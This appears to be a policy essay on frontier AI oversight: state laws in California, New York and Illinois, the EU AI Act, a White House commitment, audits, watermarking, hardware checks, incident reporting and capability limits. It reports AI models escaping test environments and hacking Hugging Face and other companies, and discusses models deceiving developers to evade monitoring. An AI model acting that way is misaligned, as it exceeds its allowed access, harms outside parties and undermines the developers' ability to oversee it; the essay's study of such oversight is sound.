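California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

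The company still decides what its framework contains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state could therefore fine a company for breaking a pause commitment, but probably not if the company withdrew the commitment first, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

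New York's RAISE Act, amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions but adds that no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the oversight office's costs. This is a better way to fund oversight than that of the 1838 steamboat law, under which inspectors depended on fees from the owners whose boats they inspected.

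The New York office is very new. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the governor said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Developers have been able to register since 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

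Illinois followed with a law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
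| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Few developers would build a separate model for the rest of the country, so the three laws work much like a national standard.

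*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The lifeboat table of 1894 supports this, since ships outgrew it within a few years. But a published risk assessment protects people only if someone reads it and can act on it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Developers must document these models. For the most capable ones, they must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

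The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can fine developers directly, according to the compliance site ComplianceHub. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the duties for many "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and others to 2028. These duties mainly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring, so the delay matters less for the dangers of the most capable models.

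### How California's law applied to the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California's law did not clearly require OpenAI to report this. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
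- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody died, and no one has reported damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to that clause and covers only tests designed to provoke that kind of deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. A regulator could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI. They may simply have found a flaw and exploited it.

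OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement and other authorities. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI disclosed its part. California may require a hacked company to reveal a data breach to the public, but it places no equivalent duty on a developer whose model did the hacking. New York's law uses the same four-part definition, so it will have the same gap when it takes effect.

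### A federal order and a joint promise

The federal government has compelled a developer to act at least once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of the model's release. A hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, is unusually easy to suspend because the company can cut everyone off at once. But the order covered only that model, and by November Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. American developers still do not need a licence to train or release a model, whereas nuclear operators need one to run a plant.

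At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls to monitor models and stop them from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Donald Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

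The commitment came about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Unlike after the steamboat and train disasters, Congress had no bill close to passing. The president opposed legislation, and the Speaker of the House said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. Public attention therefore led to a promise rather than a law. Outside researchers could find evidence for only about half of what companies had promised in the White House commitments of 2023. The new promise also focuses on audits and internal controls, which companies have been slow to accept.

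### Audits, marking and hardware checks

An independent audit counts as built when experts with access to a developer's private records regularly check its safety claims, and someone can make the developer fix what they find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the developer, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their systems.

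The developer normally pays for the audit, and Illinois will require screening for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could ignore would be much weaker. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals, including Chinese companies, test one another's models, which is closer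 to how nuclear operators inspect one another through INPO.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour on their own, and that companies should be required to fix faults. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. Outside auditing is fairly easy to retrofit because auditors can start work at an existing company without rebuilding anything. Finding enough competent and independent people would probably take longer.

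Marking AI-generated content is further along. This safeguard would count as built when nearly all generated pictures, sound and text carried a mark that software could detect, and publishers told people about it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required new AI systems to mark their output this way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Cobalt. Content already in circulation can stay unmarked.

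Marking AI output costs developers little, and most developers of image or sound generators were already doing it by the end of 2024. Marking works poorly if some developers don't do it, because people can't assume that an unmarked picture is real. Someone who downloads a model may also be able to remove the marking software. The EU can enforce the rule against big companies, but a forger has good reason to use a tool that doesn't mark its output.

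Hardware checks on large training runs are the least developed of these safeguards. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the run. The check would count as built once inspectors could reliably detect an undeclared run. State laws that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations currently depend on developers to report their own totals honestly, but California has told its Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which models its law covers.

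A run that large is hard to do on a few machines. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 7,900 years, so finishing in three months would require about 32,000 of them. A few companies design nearly all of these chips, and governments could require them to add the checks. Nvidia, the largest, has publicly opposed kill switches and hidden access in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A device that only records activity is less dangerous than one that can shut a chip down, but it would still need protection from tampering.

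Chips already in use are a smaller obstacle than old cars. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only an eighth of it after three years, even if none wore out. The bigger problem is that checks in one country would do little about a secret run in another.

| Safeguard | Who pays | Useful if rivals abstain? | Who could enforce it | Visibility of harm | Retrofit |
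|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers, mostly in legal risk | Yes | States and the EU | Low unless someone reports it | Easy |
| Independent audits | Developers | Partly | Illinois from 2028, or a standards body | Low | Fairly easy |
| Marking AI content | Developers and publishers | Poorly | The EU | High once someone exposes a fake | Easy for hosted models only |
| Hardware checks | Chip makers and data centres | Poorly | Governments of chip-making countries | Very low | Gets easier as chips are replaced |
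| Capability limits | Mainly the leading developer | Partly | Nobody yet | Very low before a disaster | Impossible for released weights |

### Incident reporting in full

A reporting system counts as built when developers promptly tell an authority about serious escapes and break-ins, including those that hurt nobody, and the authority can investigate and get the fault fixed. California already has a reporting channel, but its definition of an incident excludes most near misses. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving developers' models.

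Writing a report takes little staff time, so the greater cost of reporting is the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI now faces a class action alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer fraud law, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball. A company that thought it had a one in five chance of getting caught for failing to report would expect to pay at most $200,000 in fines under California's law. A big lawsuit could cost much more, so the fine alone gives the company little reason to report.

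Confidentiality reduces this problem. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records laws, which makes it safer for companies to be frank. But outsiders can't tell whether officials have ignored a report, whereas they can tell when an NTSB recommendation has been ignored. California will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly summaries starting in January 2027.

A report is useful even if other developers stay silent, because officials can warn everyone about the flaw. But the company that reports may look more dangerous than its silent competitors. In July, according to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped. CNN then reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a case. Google confirmed one in September, so the two companies' earlier silence had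 been poor evidence that their models were safer.

State attorneys general can enforce reporting, but they first have to learn that an incident happened. They can learn this from victims who notice an intrusion or from employees, whom California protects when they report serious dangers. Each state will see only the reports companies send it, so *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

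Retrofitting a reporting system mostly means changing the definition of an incident. California requires officials to review each year which developers and models the law should cover, but doesn't require them to review what counts as an incident. From 2028, New York's office must recommend any updates to the law it thinks necessary in yearly reports, so it can regularly propose changes to the definition.

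### Limits on capability in full

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

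Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the next four words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

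A numerical measure is easier to check than a phrase like "sufficiently dangerous". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. A developer could make a model much better at hacking without changing how well it predicts text.

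Older evidence supports Kaplan's criticism. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did, though those models were far less capable than people at most other things. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, particularly if inspectors ran the tests themselves.

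A capability limit counts as built when developers have agreed on a measure and a threshold, an outside body tests their models, and a developer holds back a model that exceeds the limit without enough safeguards. The leading developer is the first to lose sales and time, because it reaches the limit first. A company far behind loses nothing until it reaches the limit and can catch up in the meantime, so its signature is weak evidence of commitment.

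A limit has some value even if rivals do not join it, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that slows down protects everyone until a rival overtakes it. Developers have already weakened their individual pause commitments under competitive pressure. A joint limit is meant to relieve that pressure, but it can do so only if each company can check that the others are complying.

Nobody currently enforces such a limit. Competition law might even forbid rivals from agreeing on one without government approval. The order against Fable 5 suggests the US government could hold back a model, but a limit would also have to cover models a company uses only internally, and outsiders may not know those exist.

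An agreed figure would give developers the kind of clear line that helped players cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But everyone would know that crossing it slightly might do no harm, so any breach would need to carry a penalty, such as losing access to chips or customers.

The public can't see the harm that a capability limit is meant to prevent, because that harm has not happened yet. Developers can easily retrofit a limit while a model remains on their own computers, but they can't once people have downloaded its weights.

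### Estimates for both safeguards

Public forecasts of whether these safeguards will be working by a given date are hard to find. The percentages below are the author's estimates for the end of 2029, inferred from the evidence on earlier safeguards. Each is the probability that a step succeeds if all the steps before it have succeeded.

| Step | Incident reporting | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|
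| A clear rule exists | 80% | 40% |
| Leading developers comply and outsiders can check | 85% | 50% |
| It leads a developer to fix or hold back a model | 80% | 40% |
| All three | About 54% | 8% |

For incident reporting, at least one of California, New York and the EU would have to require reports of serious escapes that hurt nobody. The estimate for that step is high because the offices already exist and the July incident exposed the gap. The estimate would fall if Congress overrode state laws, which it has tried to do before, without replacing them with an equally strong federal rule. The least certain step is probably whether officials will do much with the reports, since they will have few staff who understand the models.

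The figures for capability limits cover only the leading American developers. There is a fair chance that these companies will announce a common measure, because they are already discussing one and a vague limit would require little of them. It is much less likely that one of them will hold back a finished model because of it. If the leading Chinese developers also had to join, the estimate would fall to perhaps 2 or 3 per cent. A serious accident could quickly raise all of these figures.

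### Why history may be a poor guide to AI

AI may be easier to control than the historical cases suggest. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they can update a hosted model for every customer at once. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI for some of the checking, such as summarising records that are too sensitive for auditors to see directly.

Leaders of AI companies also talk openly about the danger, which makes it easier for officials to justify rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated after the White House meeting that AI has "very real risks". By contrast, the makers of leaded petrol spent decades reassuring the public, and British shipowners saw little need for more lifeboats.

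Both advantages have limits. Leaded petrol had few producers but was not controlled early, and an executive who sincerely fears AI may still race to build it first. Months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to emails that The New York Times obtained and Duball describes. Public warnings can also help a company look responsible or win rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, although the current state laws put most of their duties on large developers.

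The speed of AI development is the strongest reason to think that AI will be harder to safeguard than earlier technologies. California's law took effect about 15 months after the veto of SB 1047, whereas the main steamboat rules took 28 years. Yet within seven months, advances in models had made the law's definition of an incident outdated. Illinois's first audits will begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and developers will probably have replaced their leading models more than once by then.

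Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove much of the advantage of having few developers, because their makers can't recall them. The best ones come from China and are some months behind the leading hosted models. If that gap lasts, a capability limit obeyed only by developers of hosted models would still give everyone else months to prepare before a downloadable model exceeded it.
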